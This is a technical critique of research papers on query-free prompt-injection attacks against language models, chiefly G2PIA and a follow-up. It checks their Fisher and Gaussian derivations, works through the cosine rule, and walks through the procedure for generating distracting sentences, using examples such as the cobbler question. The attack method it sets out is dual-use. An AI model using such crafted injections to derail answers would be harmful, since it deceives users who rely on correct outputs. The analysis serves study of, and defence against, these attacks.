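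A query-free attacker has no access to the target's gradients. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate F for image classifiers from output probabilities alone, by making small random changes to the image. This method doesn't help against a chatbot, because a user can send only actual words.

### What the derivations assume

In the appendices of both 2024 papers, Zhang and colleagues write that they "cannot confirm whether these assumptions or preconditions hold or not", because a black-box attacker does not know the model's form or parameters. They offer the theory as a guide to designing the attack. Their reason is fair for GPT-4, but they also attacked Llama 2, whose weights are public, and could have tested some of the assumptions there.

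The Gaussian theorem centres the answers on the question's own embedding. Taken literally, this makes the question itself the most probable reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that questions and answers usually occupy different regions, but argue that relevant answers still tend to lie closer to the question than irrelevant ones. A constant offset between questions and answers would not affect the result, because it would cancel out. But the theorem does require that when the question moves, the average answer moves by the same distance in the same direction.

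With mathematics questions, an edit that moves the embedding further can change the answer less. One of the questions in *Target-driven Attack* concerns a cobbler who mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour and works 35 hours a week. Changing 3 to 4 barely alters the text, but changes the answer from 105 to 140. Adding a sentence about the cobbler's hobbies would probably move the embedding further, and should leave the answer at 105. The divergence depends on the distance between m(x) and m(x′), where m(x) is the average answer to question x, and an attacker cannot find that distance without querying the model.

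The theorem also assumes that the answers to every question have the same covariance S. A request to name the capital of France has one good answer, while a request to name a cat has thousands, so the spread of answers should differ. An injection can also change the spread without changing the mean. In one dimension, doubling the standard deviation of the answers produces a divergence of 0.32 nats, although the Mahalanobis distance between the means is zero.

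The Fisher approximation allows for such differences, because F depends on x. However, *Target-driven Attack* sets F equal to S⁻¹ and estimates a single S for all 300 questions in a test. The algorithm starts with the covariance of the question embeddings, then alternates between computing an attack vector for each question and recalculating S from the differences between the attack vectors and the questions. It never uses the target's answers, so S cannot show which directions the target is sensitive to. Zhang and colleagues also give the size of S as 300 × 300, but it should be 768 × 768 because each embedding has 768 numbers. Even at the correct size, S could not be inverted, because it would be an average over only 300 differences between attack vectors and questions.

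Setting F equal to S⁻¹ can fail even when the attacker knows the model perfectly. According to the 2026 paper, the rank of F, the number of independent directions in which it is not zero, cannot exceed the number of classes. For a question with five possible answers and an embedding of 768 numbers, F therefore has at least 763 independent directions in which a small move has no effect on the output. The inverse of a covariance matrix has no such directions, so no S can match F exactly.

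Both derivations also rely on the one-to-one map between texts and vectors, but *Target-driven Attack* notes in a footnote that slightly different texts may have the same embedding. If the questions with 3 and 4 pairs of shoes shared a vector, that vector would have two correct answers.

The Taylor expansion also uses the slope of the model's output at x, so the model must have an output for vectors close to x that don't correspond to any text. A language model has such outputs if x consists of its own token embeddings, since the layers above can process any numbers. In the attacks, however, x is a BERT embedding, which GPT-4 never receives. GPT-4 assigns no probabilities to the points between BERT embeddings, so the gradients that make up F are undefined as well as unknown.

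Finally, the Gaussian theorem requires continuous outputs. Zhang and colleagues begin with a discrete version, in which the same formula assigns probabilities to a finite list of answers, but switch to the continuous one because its divergence is easier to calculate. A model with only two answers shows how much this switch can change.

### A model with two answers

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, the right answer is at (2, 0), the wrong one is at (−2, 0), and S is the identity matrix. Under the discrete Gaussian formula, the log-odds of the right answer are half the difference between its squared distance from x and the wrong answer's. This works out as w · x with w = (4, 0), so the model is an ordinary logistic classifier:

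p(right|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)).

At x = (0.5, 1), the log-odds are 2 and the right answer has probability 0.881. For a logistic model, F = p(1 − p) wwᵀ. Here p(1 − p) is 0.105, so the top-left entry of F is 1.68 and the other entries are zero. The continuous Gaussian theorem uses S⁻¹ in place of F, which makes the divergence half the squared length of the move.

| Move d | Probability of the right answer afterwards | True KL | Fisher approximation | Continuous Gaussian theorem |
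|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.832 | 0.0093 | 0.0084 | 0.005 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.119 | 1.52 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.998 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

The move (0, 3) changes the embedding greatly but leaves the output unchanged, because it is at right angles to w. The continuous theorem nevertheless gives it nine times the divergence of the move that flips the answer, so an attacker who followed the theorem would choose the useless move. The model satisfies Zhang and colleagues' discrete formula exactly, so the error comes only from the switch to continuous outputs.

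The Fisher approximation correctly gives zero for (0, 3) and is about 10% too low for the small move. For the move that flips the answer, it gives only a little over half the true divergence. It also gives the same value for the opposite move, which makes the model almost certain of the right answer. Zhao and colleagues remove this ambiguity by checking the loss.

The error is much larger when the model starts out confident. At x = (2, 1) the right answer has probability 0.9997, and a move of (−4, 0) reverses the two probabilities. The true divergence is 7.99 nats, but the Fisher approximation gives 0.043 because it uses only the slope at the starting point, where the logistic curve is almost flat, and misses the steep drop further along. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe regions where a model is highly confident as stable and robust, but in this example that holds only for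 small changes.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) draw the opposite conclusion about confidence from Fisher information. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* trains image classifiers with a penalty intended to reduce the largest eigenvalue of F. To simplify the calculation, it replaces F with a matrix that measures sensitivity to the output probabilities instead of the input, and the penalty becomes the sum of 1/p over all classes. This sum is lowest when every class is equally likely, so the penalty discourages confidence.

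In the two-answer model, moving from (0.5, 1) to (2, 1) raises this sum from 9.5 to 2,983, while the largest eigenvalue of F falls from 1.68 to 0.005. They move in opposite directions because the substitute matrix does not include how strongly the input affects the probabilities, and that effect almost disappears when the model is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues report that their retrained classifiers resisted attacks better, but a smaller F at the input may not be the reason.

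### Small changes and whole sentences

The same limit applies beyond this artificial two-answer model. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses the same approximation to adjust a model's behaviour, notes that it can be larger or smaller than the true divergence. The table shows both cases, with an approximation of 0.84 where the true divergence is 1.52 in one and 0.35 in the other. An attacker therefore can't treat ½dᵀFd as a guaranteed minimum for the divergence.

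Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows with the cube of the length of the change d. They also measured the error on four image classifiers. With CIFAR-10 images whose pixels changed by at most 8/255 of their range, it averaged between 0.00003 and 0.0017, and they conclude that it can be ignored in practice. That is reasonable for changes a viewer would hardly notice, but text can't be changed so faintly, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token.

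Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, tested whether even one token is a small enough change. They made 50 variants of each of 200 messages from imaginary bank customers, each time replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. For two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small, they compared several distances between the messages with the KL divergence between the next-token distributions, averaged over both directions. The table gives the rank correlations within each group of variants, where 1 means a distance puts pairs of messages in the same order as the divergence and 0 means no relationship.

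| Distance between messages | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (ordinary) | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher matrix at one message | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the Fisher distances at both messages | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher distance added up along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The approximation uses the Fisher matrix F at one message, which is a better guide than ordinary distance but still a weak one. When Cavanagh and colleagues looked only at changes from an original message to its variants, this advantage disappeared on Qwen3-0.6B, where the two measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.21. The measure does well only when it takes F into account along the whole line between the two messages. On GPT-2-small, sensitivity was about four times as high near the middle of that line as at its ends.

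One of the original messages reports a stolen card. Replacing "you" in it with the French "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B reply entirely in French, the largest shift in output among the 50 variants. This change ranked 26th when distance was measured with the Fisher matrix at the original message, but second when distance was added up along the line.

Following the line takes an attacker more work than running the model on the altered message. It requires the model's weights and six evaluations for each pair of messages, whereas a single run gives the output distribution directly. Defenders who have the weights can use the matrix at a single message to measure how strongly an injected passage can influence an agent's next token. *GIF* (2026) describes a way to do this by considering small changes to the passage's embeddings.

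These tests also required messages with equal numbers of tokens, because otherwise there is no vector d between them in the model's own input space. G2PIA adds a sentence, so the clean and altered inputs have different lengths. A sentence encoder such as BERT solves this problem by mapping both texts to vectors of the same size, but F then no longer describes anything the target computes.

Zhao and colleagues keep their changes small, so the approximation may hold. But an attacker who maximises the divergence wants the largest possible change in output, and a Fisher matrix calculated at the clean input is least reliable for such changes.

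## From the distance to a cosine rule, and where the derivation fails

An attacker can't decide what to write from the Mahalanobis distance alone, because the distance has no maximum and depends on the unknown matrix S. Zhang and colleagues address the first problem by rewriting the maximisation, and the second by aiming for a chosen cosine instead of a distance. The rewriting contains an error that turns a search for a distant vector into a search for a nearby one. This error would remain even if every assumption behind the two theorems held.

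### From a vector of length 1 to the shortest vector

To keep the distance finite, Zhang and colleagues fix the length of x′ at 1. They argue that the direction of a text embedding usually matters more than its length, as the wide use of cosine similarity suggests. The problem is then to

maximise (x′ − x)ᵀS⁻¹(x′ − x), with |x′| = 1.

They treat this as equivalent to maximising a ratio over all vectors x′ except zero:

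maximise (x′ − x)ᵀS⁻¹(x′ − x) / |x′|².

Next they turn the ratio into a problem about length:

minimise |x′|, with (x′ − x)ᵀS⁻¹(x′ − x) ≤ 1.

In two dimensions, the vectors that meet this last condition fill an ellipse centred on the clean question x. The solution is the point of the ellipse closest to the origin.

If the origin lies outside the ellipse, the closest point is on the edge, where calculus gives the condition

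x′ + kS⁻¹(x′ − x) = 0.

Here k is a positive number, called a Lagrange multiplier, whose value puts x′ exactly on the edge. Multiplying by S and rearranging gives the closed-form solution

x′* = (S + kI)⁻¹ k x,

where I is the identity matrix. This last step is correct. The errors come earlier, in the move from the first problem to the third.

*Target-driven Attack* gives convexity as the reason for the rewriting. The first problem is not convex, so a method that improves x′ step by step could get stuck at a point that is only locally best. The third problem is convex, which removes this risk. But an attacker who knew S could solve the first problem as it stands. Optimising a quadratic function over a sphere is a standard task in numerical computing, and *Sublinear-Time Quadratic Minimization via Spectral Decomposition of Matrices* (2018) notes that algorithms can do it in polynomial time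 despite the lack of convexity. *On denoising modulo 1 samples of a function* (2017) explains that the solution is closely linked to a single equation in one unknown.

### Why the three problems differ

Dividing by |x′|² is valid when the numerator also scales with the square of the length of x′. For example, x′ᵀS⁻¹x′ quadruples when x′ doubles in length, so its ratio to |x′|² depends only on direction. Maximising that ratio over all vectors therefore gives the same direction as maximising the numerator over vectors of length 1.

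The numerator in the attack papers contains x′ − x, and x stays fixed when x′ changes length. One of the test cases in *Target-driven Attack* has x = (3, 2) and a covariance matrix S with 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the distance is

D² = (x′₁ − 3)²/4 + (x′₂ − 2)².

The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) point the same way, but their ratios are 5 and 1.06. At (0.1, 0) the ratio is 610, and at (0.01, 0) it is over 62,000. As x′ approaches zero, the numerator approaches 6.25 and the denominator approaches zero, so the ratio has no maximum. A correct version would replace x′ with x′/|x′| in the numerator and drop the denominator.

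The step from the ratio to the shortest vector adds a second error. Minimising |x′| is presumably meant to make the fraction large by shrinking its denominator while holding its numerator at some level. That would require the numerator to be at least 1, but Zhang and colleagues require it to be at most 1, which caps the distance they set out to maximise. Under the Gaussian theorem, the divergence is half the distance, so no solution can produce a KL divergence above 0.5 nats.

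Reversing the inequality wouldn't fix the derivation. In the test case, the zero vector is at a distance of 6.25 from x, so it would meet the reversed condition, and no vector is shorter.

The scale of S also affects the two problems differently. Multiplying S by 10 divides every distance by 10, so the furthest vector of length 1 stays the same. In the rewritten problem, the same change enlarges the ellipse until it contains the origin. The solution then becomes the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine with x is undefined.

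Zhang and colleagues kept the shortest-vector problem when they published the G2PIA paper at a data-mining conference in 2024. The conference version of *Target-driven Attack* also keeps the ratio.

### A worked example

*Target-driven Attack* tests its gradient algorithm on the case x = (3, 2). A plot shows that the algorithm finds the point of the ellipse closest to the origin. This confirms that the algorithm solves the rewritten problem, but neither 2024 paper compares this solution with the solution to the original problem. The comparison below solves both problems directly.

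For the rewritten problem, the closed form gives x′₁ = 3k/(4 + k) and x′₂ = 2k/(1 + k). Putting these into D² = 1 gives

36/(4 + k)² + 4/(1 + k)² = 1,

which has the positive solution k = 2.955. The papers' attack vector is therefore (1.27, 1.49), with a length of 1.96.

For the original problem, the best and worst vectors of length 1 both satisfy S⁻¹(x′ − x) = m x′ for some number m. This makes x′₁ = 0.75/(0.25 − m) and x′₂ = 2/(1 − m). Setting the length to 1 gives

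0.5625/(0.25 − m)² + 4/(1 − m)² = 1.

The equation has two solutions, m = −1.29 for the vector closest to x and m = 3.07 for the vector furthest from it.

| Vector | Coordinates | Cosine with x | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of the rewritten problem | (1.27, 1.49) | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The same vector, scaled to length 1 | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| Closest to x at length 1 | (0.49, 0.87) | 0.89 | 1.42 |
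| Furthest from x at length 1 | (−0.27, −0.96) | −0.76 | 5.73 |

Zhang and colleagues' solution, when scaled to the length they originally required, has a divergence less than 1% of the way from the lowest available value to the highest.

The paper's second test case swaps the two variances, so that S has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The rewritten problem then gives the vector (2.20, 0.81), with a cosine of 0.97. Scaled to length 1, this vector has a divergence of 2.47 nats. The minimum at that length is 2.45 and the maximum is 8.53.

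The disagreement is greatest when S is the identity matrix and the distance is ordinary squared distance. The unit vector furthest from x then points in the opposite direction to x, with a cosine of −1, but the closed form becomes kx/(1 + k), which points in the same direction as x, with a cosine of 1.

The furthest vector has a negative cosine with x for any S, not only for the choices above. If x′ and x have components of the same sign along a principal direction (an eigenvector) of S, reversing that component of x′ leaves its length unchanged and moves it further from x. The components of the furthest vector and x therefore have opposite signs along every principal direction where x has a component, which makes their cosine negative.

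By contrast, the closed form multiplies the component of x in a direction where S has variance s by k/(s + k), which lies between 0 and 1. This can shrink a component but never reverse it, so the result's cosine with x is always positive.

### Replacing the solution with a cosine

Even the closed form is out of reach for a black-box attacker, because it contains S. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the condition

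|cos(x′, x) − g| < δ,

where g is a chosen value between 0 and 1 and δ is a tolerance. Their usual settings are g = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, so an injected sentence passes if its cosine with the clean question is between 0.45 and 0.55.

The range from 0 to 1 excludes the vector that maximises the distance, since that vector has a negative cosine for every S. The condition could still approximate the rewritten problem, which is how Zhang and colleagues present it. They support it with a diagram in which x′ moves along the ellipse from a point A, through the solution, to a point B. According to the caption, the length of x′ falls and then rises, while the cosine rises and then falls.

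*Target-driven Attack* reprints the diagram with a different caption, in which the cosine keeps rising from A to B. The worked example supports this second version. Moving along the ellipse from (1, 2) through (1.27, 1.49) to (1.8, 1.2), the length goes from 2.24 to 1.96 to 2.16, and the cosine from 0.87 to 0.96 to 1. In this example, an attacker can't find the solution by looking for the highest cosine, and one who doesn't know S can't recognize the solution from its cosine of 0.96.

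In an appendix to the G2PIA paper, Zhang and colleagues add that the KL divergence rises to a maximum and then falls along the same path. This can't be right, because D² = 1 everywhere on the edge of the ellipse, so the divergence there is always 0.5 nats under the Gaussian theorem. They cite their attack's success rate, which peaked at g = 0.5, as confirmation of the rise and fall. The peak may be real, but it needs another explanation.

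They also argue that g can't be exactly 0 or 1. They correctly rule out 0, because a cosine of 0 would require k = 0, which makes x′ the zero vector. They say a cosine of 1 is impossible because it would require x to be an eigenvector of S, and x can be the embedding of any input. But this shows only that the cosine isn't 1 for every input. For example, with x = (3, 0) and variances of 4 and 1, the closest point of the ellipse is (1, 0), and the cosine is 1. When S is the identity, the cosine is 1 for every x longer than 1.

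Their other argument is that two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 1 are identical, so they must represent the same text and get the same answer. This follows if each text has its own vector. But the two arguments rule out only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and any value in between is still possible.

The rewritten problem limits the cosine once S is known. If the largest variance in S is 4 times the smallest, as in both test cases, the solution's cosine with x is above 0.8 for every x. A cosine of 0.5 requires the largest variance to be at least about 14 times the smallest. The variances of text embeddings may well be that uneven, but an attacker who doesn't know S has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.9.

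A cosine also leaves much of the distance undetermined. In the first test case, the two vectors of length 1 that have a cosine of 0.5 with x are (−0.06, 1.00), with a divergence of 1.68 nats, and (0.90, −0.44), with a divergence of 3.54 nats. A BERT embedding has 768 dimensions, so infinitely many directions share each cosine between −1 and 1, and their distances from the question can vary widely.

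### How the follow-up estimates its target vector

*Target-driven Attack* does not use the cosine rule. It estimates S from the questions, solves the rewritten problem for each question, and picks the candidate text whose embedding is closest to the resulting vector. The rewriting error therefore affects it in full, because the constraint keeps that vector close to the clean question.

The way it estimates S makes this worse. In each round, the algorithm places every attack vector at a distance of exactly 1 from its question, measured with the current S. After it recalculates S, the average distance for the same vectors equals the number of dimensions, assuming that S can be inverted. With 768 dimensions, the average rises from 1 to 768, so the new S is much smaller than the old one.

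In n dimensions, the geometric mean of the variances in S falls by a factor of at least n in each round. If the rounds continue, S shrinks towards zero in all directions except possibly one, and the attack vectors approach the questions they were supposed to move away from. The algorithm stops when S changes by less than a set tolerance, so how far S shrinks depends on the tolerance and on the scale of the embeddings.

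### Limiting the size of the change

The attacker can avoid the rewriting by fixing the length of the change d = x′ − x instead of the length of x′. Every part of dᵀS⁻¹d then scales with d, so dividing by |d|² is legitimate, and the best direction is the eigenvector of S⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. Zhao et al. and Miyato et al. limited the change this way years before the attack papers.

In the first test case, the best direction is (0, 1). A move of length 1 along it, to (3, 3) or (3, 1), gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. The papers' solution requires a move of length 1.80 for the same divergence. A move of that length in the best direction would give 1.62 nats.

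Later work by some of the same researchers uses this constraint. Zhang and colleagues measure the robustness of image classifiers with changes of length 1. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the length at ε. Both start from the Fisher approximation and omit the shortest-vector step.

Wei and colleagues also reduce the computation needed to find the eigenvector. For a classifier with K classes, they decompose a K × K matrix and convert its top eigenvector into that of the full Fisher matrix. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, the smaller matrix has 10 rows instead of 3,072. Unlike the theory, their training algorithm keeps only the sign of each entry in the eigenvector and changes every pixel value by the same amount. It also doesn't check which of the two opposite directions harms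 the classifier.

Holding the size of the change constant repairs the derivation, but the result still doesn't give a query-free attacker a usable rule for choosing text. The best direction depends entirely on S or the Fisher matrix, and the attacker knows neither. If they assume S is the identity, every direction is equally good.

### The sentence and the full prompt

In the theorems, x is the input before the attack and x′ is the input after it, so x′ should be the clean question combined with the injected sentence. G2PIA instead uses the cosine rule to compare the clean question with the injected sentence alone. It then adds the sentence to the question and sends both to the model, but the rule never uses the embedding of the combined text.

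The difference can be large. Suppose an encoder averaged all the token vectors in a text, and that a question had 50 tokens and an injected sentence had 10. If the question and the sentence each had an embedding of length 1 and their cosine were 0.5, the combined text would have a cosine of 0.99 with the question. The move from x to x′ would be one sixth as long as the rule implies, and the divergence under the Gaussian theorem would be 1/36 as large. Even if the cosine between the question and the sentence were −0.5, the combined text would have a cosine of 0.98 with the question. BERT doesn't simply average fixed token vectors, so its figures would differ, but a long question would probably reduce the effect of a short injected sentence there too.

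Zhang and colleagues see the combination as an advantage, because the surrounding question helps hide the sentence and the sentence interferes with the model's answer. If so, the attack works by distracting the model while it reads the question, and the distance between two separate texts doesn't describe that process. *Target-driven Attack* avoids this particular mismatch by embedding each altered question as a whole before comparing it with the target vector.

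The cosine also depends on the encoder, which is BERT rather than the target model. Stretching one axis of an embedding space changes the angles between vectors, so two encoders can give the same pair of sentences different cosines. A band of 0.45 to 0.55 may therefore select quite different sentences depending on the encoder.

### What remains of the rule

Zhang and colleagues offer the theory only as a guide. This answers doubts about assumptions that they can't check on a closed model, but not doubts about the rewriting, which anyone can check by hand. In the worked example, the method chooses a vector close to the minimum even though the outputs are Gaussian and S is known.

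A cosine rule can come from a simpler argument. An attacker wants the injected text to differ from the question, but also to stay on the same subject, so that it looks natural and the model doesn't ignore it. If S is the identity and x′ has length 1, the distance is

D² = 1 + |x|² − 2|x| cos(x′, x),

which falls as the cosine rises. An attacker who maximised this distance, while requiring a cosine of at least g to keep the text relevant, would choose a cosine of exactly g. This produces the same rule without the ratio or the ellipse. It also shows that g is a limit on relevance, which the attacker has to set by judgement or by experiment.

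Zhang and colleagues chose it by testing nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 against GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and keeping the one with the highest success rate. They noted that the best value may vary with the model or the data. The band around 0.5 is therefore an empirical rule for filtering sentences, tuned with one encoder on one model's answers.

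## How the query-free attack builds its sentence

In G2PIA, the cosine band is the second of two filters. The first works on single words and keeps the added sentence on the question's subject. Zhang and colleagues write the final problem as "minimise 1" subject to these two conditions. Since 1 never changes, every sentence that passes both filters is equally good, and the search stops at the first one it finds. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes G2PIA as reformulating prompt injection as an optimisation problem, which is true of the theory, but the finished attack only looks for a sentence that passes both filters.

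### The procedure

The attack on one question goes as follows.

1. Find the first subject, verb and object in the text. Zhang and colleagues assume that the opening sentence usually sums up the rest, and that these three words carry its meaning.
2. Keep the subject, since changing it would alter the meaning a great deal.
3. Replace the verb and object with random synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A replacement passes if its word2vec distance from the original word, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, is below 0.2.
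4. Add a random number between 10 and 100.
5. Ask a helper model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write a sentence using the subject, verb, object and number. Accept the sentence if its BERT embedding has a cosine between 0.45 and 0.55 with that of the question. Otherwise, ask for another.
6. Insert the accepted sentence, normally after the question, and send the result to the target.

A distance below 0.2 means a cosine similarity above 0.8, so the word filter is fairly strict. But word2vec has only one vector per word, so the filter can't check whether a synonym fits the original word's sense in the question. For example, "mend" can mean "heal" or "repair", but only "repair" makes sense for shoes.

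The attacker sends nothing to the target until the last step, but may send the helper several requests for each question. One of the seven targets, gpt-4-0125-preview, is also the helper. The attack still counts as query-free there because the attacker asks the model to write a sentence, not to answer a trial version of the altered question. However, Zhang and colleagues queried GPT-3.5 to tune both filters, so only the individual attacks are query-free.

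The paper's overview diagram gives a sample sentence, "A cobbler repaired an Oxfords." It keeps the subject and uses a synonym for "mend", but an Oxford is a type of shoe rather than a synonym for "shoe", and the sentence contains no number. The diagram also labels the verb as random, while the steps in the text use a synonym. Rebuilding the attack from the written steps might therefore produce rather different sentences from those in the experiments.

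### The cobbler question

The sample sentence belongs to the question about the cobbler who mends 3 pairs of shoes an hour. His 35 hours consist of 8 hours a day from Monday to Thursday and 3 on Friday, from 8 am to 11 am. In a week he can mend

3 × 8 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 96 + 9 = 105 pairs.

In a longer demonstration, Zhang and colleagues add a different sentence, saying that the cobbler "obviates the need to go to the office on Friday". They try it in five places, and the model never answers 105. The last column shows the hours of work each answer implies, which is the answer divided by 3.

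| Where the sentence goes | Answer | Hours implied |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening sentence | 104 | 34.7 |
| Inside the sentence about Monday to Thursday | 96 | 32 |
| Between "on Friday" and the Friday hours | 92 | 30.7 |
| Just before the final question | 88 | 29.3 |
| At the very end | 96 | 32 |

An answer of 96 is the total without Friday, so the model probably took the added sentence to mean that the cobbler had that day off. The other answers are harder to explain as a different reading of the timetable, because no whole number of hours produces 88, 92 or 104 pairs. They look like ordinary mistakes, which the added sentence may have caused.

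Zhang and colleagues argue that the sentence is pure noise. They point out that cobblers mend shoes in the street or in a shop, not in an office. Even a cobbler with an office could skip it on Friday and still mend shoes elsewhere from 8 to 11. A model as robust as a person would therefore ignore the sentence and answer 105.

This argument takes "the office" literally, but the question mentions no other workplace, and people often use the phrase for wherever someone works. Readers of a school mathematics problem also expect every sentence to matter. Such a reader could easily conclude that the cobbler no longer works on Friday and answer 96. But the question states his Friday hours outright, and a person who doesn't need to go to work may still go. On balance, 105 seems the better answer, though 96 is a reasonable reply to a muddled question.

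Some placements also damage the original text. The one that produced 92 separates "on Friday" from the hours that belong to it. In the altered question, the cobbler obviates the need to go to the office on Friday. The statement that he only works from 8 to 11 is now in a separate sentence that doesn't name a day, so the attack has changed the structure of the timetable as well as adding to it.

By Zhang and colleagues' definition, an attack must preserve the meaning of the original text, because otherwise it attacks a different text. Yet neither filter checks whether the combined text still has the same answer. The word filter compares a few words of the added sentence with a few words of the question, and the cosine filter compares the whole sentence with the whole question.

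The recipe may even make sentences that change the answer more likely. It requires the same person, a similar action, a similar object and a number, which the premises of a word problem usually contain. Given "cobbler", "fix", "shoes" and 40, the helper could write that the cobbler can fix 40 pairs of shoes in an hour, contradicting the opening line. The cosine filter might reject this sentence, but only by chance.

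The office sentence, however, doesn't seem to come from this procedure. "Obviate" is not a synonym of "mend", the sentence is not about shoes, and it contains no number. It is therefore weak evidence about what the procedure normally produces, whichever answer is right.

### What a valid label would require

G2PIA scores answers to the altered question against the original question's label, which is the answer treated as correct, and counts any other answer as a successful attack. This scoring is valid only if the added sentence leaves the correct answer unchanged.

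Some distractors meet this condition by design. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a Bangla benchmark for mathematical reasoning, has a question about a shirt that needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. The altered version adds the price of a bolt and a discount. Both are on topic and include numbers, but neither affects how many bolts the shirt needs. The office sentence, by contrast, concerns Friday's work, which is part of what determines the cobbler's total.

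Researchers usually check distractors, even those written to be harmless. *DAGGER* (2026) adds sentences that mention people and events already in a problem, so that simple rules can't filter them out. GPT-4.1 first confirms that each altered problem keeps its answer, and then a native Bangla speaker with mathematical training reviews the problem. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) gives the model both the problem and its original solution, and uses separate prompts to write a distracting condition and to validate it.

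*MATH-Perturb* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which competition problems are edited so that the answers do change. An independent annotator checked every new answer, and the researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed with the annotated answer. A similar rule would have sent the cobbler question to a human reviewer as soon as a model answered 96.

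The most direct test for G2PIA would be to show the altered questions to people who haven't seen the originals, because Zhang and colleagues' claim is about what a person would do. The label would remain valid if nearly everyone still answered 105, but if a substantial share answered 96, the question would be ambiguous and the scorer should drop it.

Invalid labels could affect the success rate considerably. Suppose a model answers 100 clean questions correctly and 45 of its answers change under attack, a success rate of 45%. If in 15 of those cases the added sentence changed the question's meaning and the model answered the new question correctly, the scorer should remove all 15 cases, which leaves 30 successes out of 85, or 35%. Invalid labels can also make the rate too low, because a model that gives the old answer to a changed question is wrong but is scored as having resisted the attack.

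Even with a strict similarity limit, labels still need to be checked, because a small edit can change the correct answer. In *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a later attack that does query its target. They replace verbs and plural nouns and try to keep the altered text's similarity to the original at 0.80 or more. One of their sample questions is how many ounces of fudge three friends ate, given amounts that add up to 4 pounds. The correct answer is 64, but replacing "ounces" with "pounds" would make it 4 while changing hardly any of the text.

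### Solving for an attack vector

*Target-driven Attack*, which Zhang and colleagues present as an extension of their earlier work, replaces the cosine rule with two alternating calculations. One finds an attack vector z for each question x, and the other re-estimates the covariance S.

To find z, Zhang and colleagues solve the shortest-vector problem by projected gradient descent. They factor S into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and write z as x + Lt. The requirement that z lie in the ellipse around x then becomes the simpler requirement that t have a length of at most 1. Starting from a random t, the algorithm takes a small step that shortens z,

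t ← t − αLᵀ(Lt + x), with α = 0.05,

and then rescales t to length 1, in case the step has taken it outside the permitted region.

In the earlier example with x = (3, 2) and variances of 4 and 1, suppose the algorithm starts at t = (0, −1), so z is (3, 1) and has a length of 3.16. The step moves t to (−0.3, −1.05), and rescaling changes this to (−0.27, −0.96). Now z is (2.45, 1.04), and its length falls to 2.66. Further rounds bring z to the closed-form solution, (1.27, 1.49).

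Two details of the algorithm are wrong, although neither invalidates this example. A correct projection would leave t unchanged when its length is below 1, but the algorithm always rescales it to length 1. If the ellipse contains the origin, the correct solution to the shortest-vector problem is the zero vector, but the algorithm returns a point on the ellipse's edge.

The other mistake is in the stopping rule. The algorithm is supposed to stop when the length of Lᵀ(Lt + x), which is half the gradient, falls below 0.2. The gradient is zero at a minimum inside the permitted region, but this minimum lies on the edge, where the gradient can be large. In the example, this length is 2.95 at the solution and exceeds 2 everywhere on the ellipse. The algorithm therefore runs to its limit of 1,000 iterations, which wastes time but still gives the right point.

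A very small S causes the opposite problem. L is then small too, so the test can succeed after a single step, wherever t is. The algorithm would then return an almost random point on a tiny ellipse around the question. This could happen in later rounds, since the re-estimation tends to shrink S each time.

### Re-estimating the covariance

To re-estimate S, write dᵢ for the difference zᵢ − xᵢ between the attack vector and the embedding of question i. Zhang and colleagues choose the S that minimises

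Σ [ dᵢᵀS⁻¹dᵢ + ln det S ],

where the sum runs over all N questions. Without the determinant term, making S enormous would bring every distance close to zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

S = (1/N) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ.

This is the standard estimate of the covariance of the differences dᵢ if their mean is zero, but the algorithm produced those differences itself. In the Gaussian theorem, S describes how a model's answers spread around the question, so the matching estimate would average (y − x)(y − x)ᵀ over answers y. Because the algorithm uses no answers, it would give the same S for any target model, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

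An attacker could do better without querying the target. They could embed the reference answers that come with the test sets and compare them with the questions, or collect answers from an open model as a surrogate for the target. Both methods would measure the spread of some answers, though not the target's own, and both would still depend on the Gaussian assumption.

The two calculations also have conflicting objectives. In Zhang and colleagues' initial joint problem, the attacker chooses both S and the attack vectors to maximise the total distance, but the re-estimation step minimises that same total, apart from the determinant term. Zhang and colleagues show that each calculation is convex when the other's result is held fixed. This doesn't prove that alternating between them solves the joint problem, or even that it improves any single quantity from round to round.

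### Too few questions for the number of dimensions

S can't be inverted because it averages only 300 terms dᵢdᵢᵀ, each of which records variation in a single direction. The embedding has 768 directions, so at least 468 have an estimated variance of exactly zero. The algorithm starts by setting every attack vector to the average question, and differences from an average add up to zero, so at the start at least 469 directions have zero variance.

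The gradient algorithm uses only L, so it avoids calculating S⁻¹, but standard routines for finding L may fail when some variances are zero. If a routine does find an L, x + Lt can move only in directions that S covers. The next S comes from those moves, so it can't add new directions.

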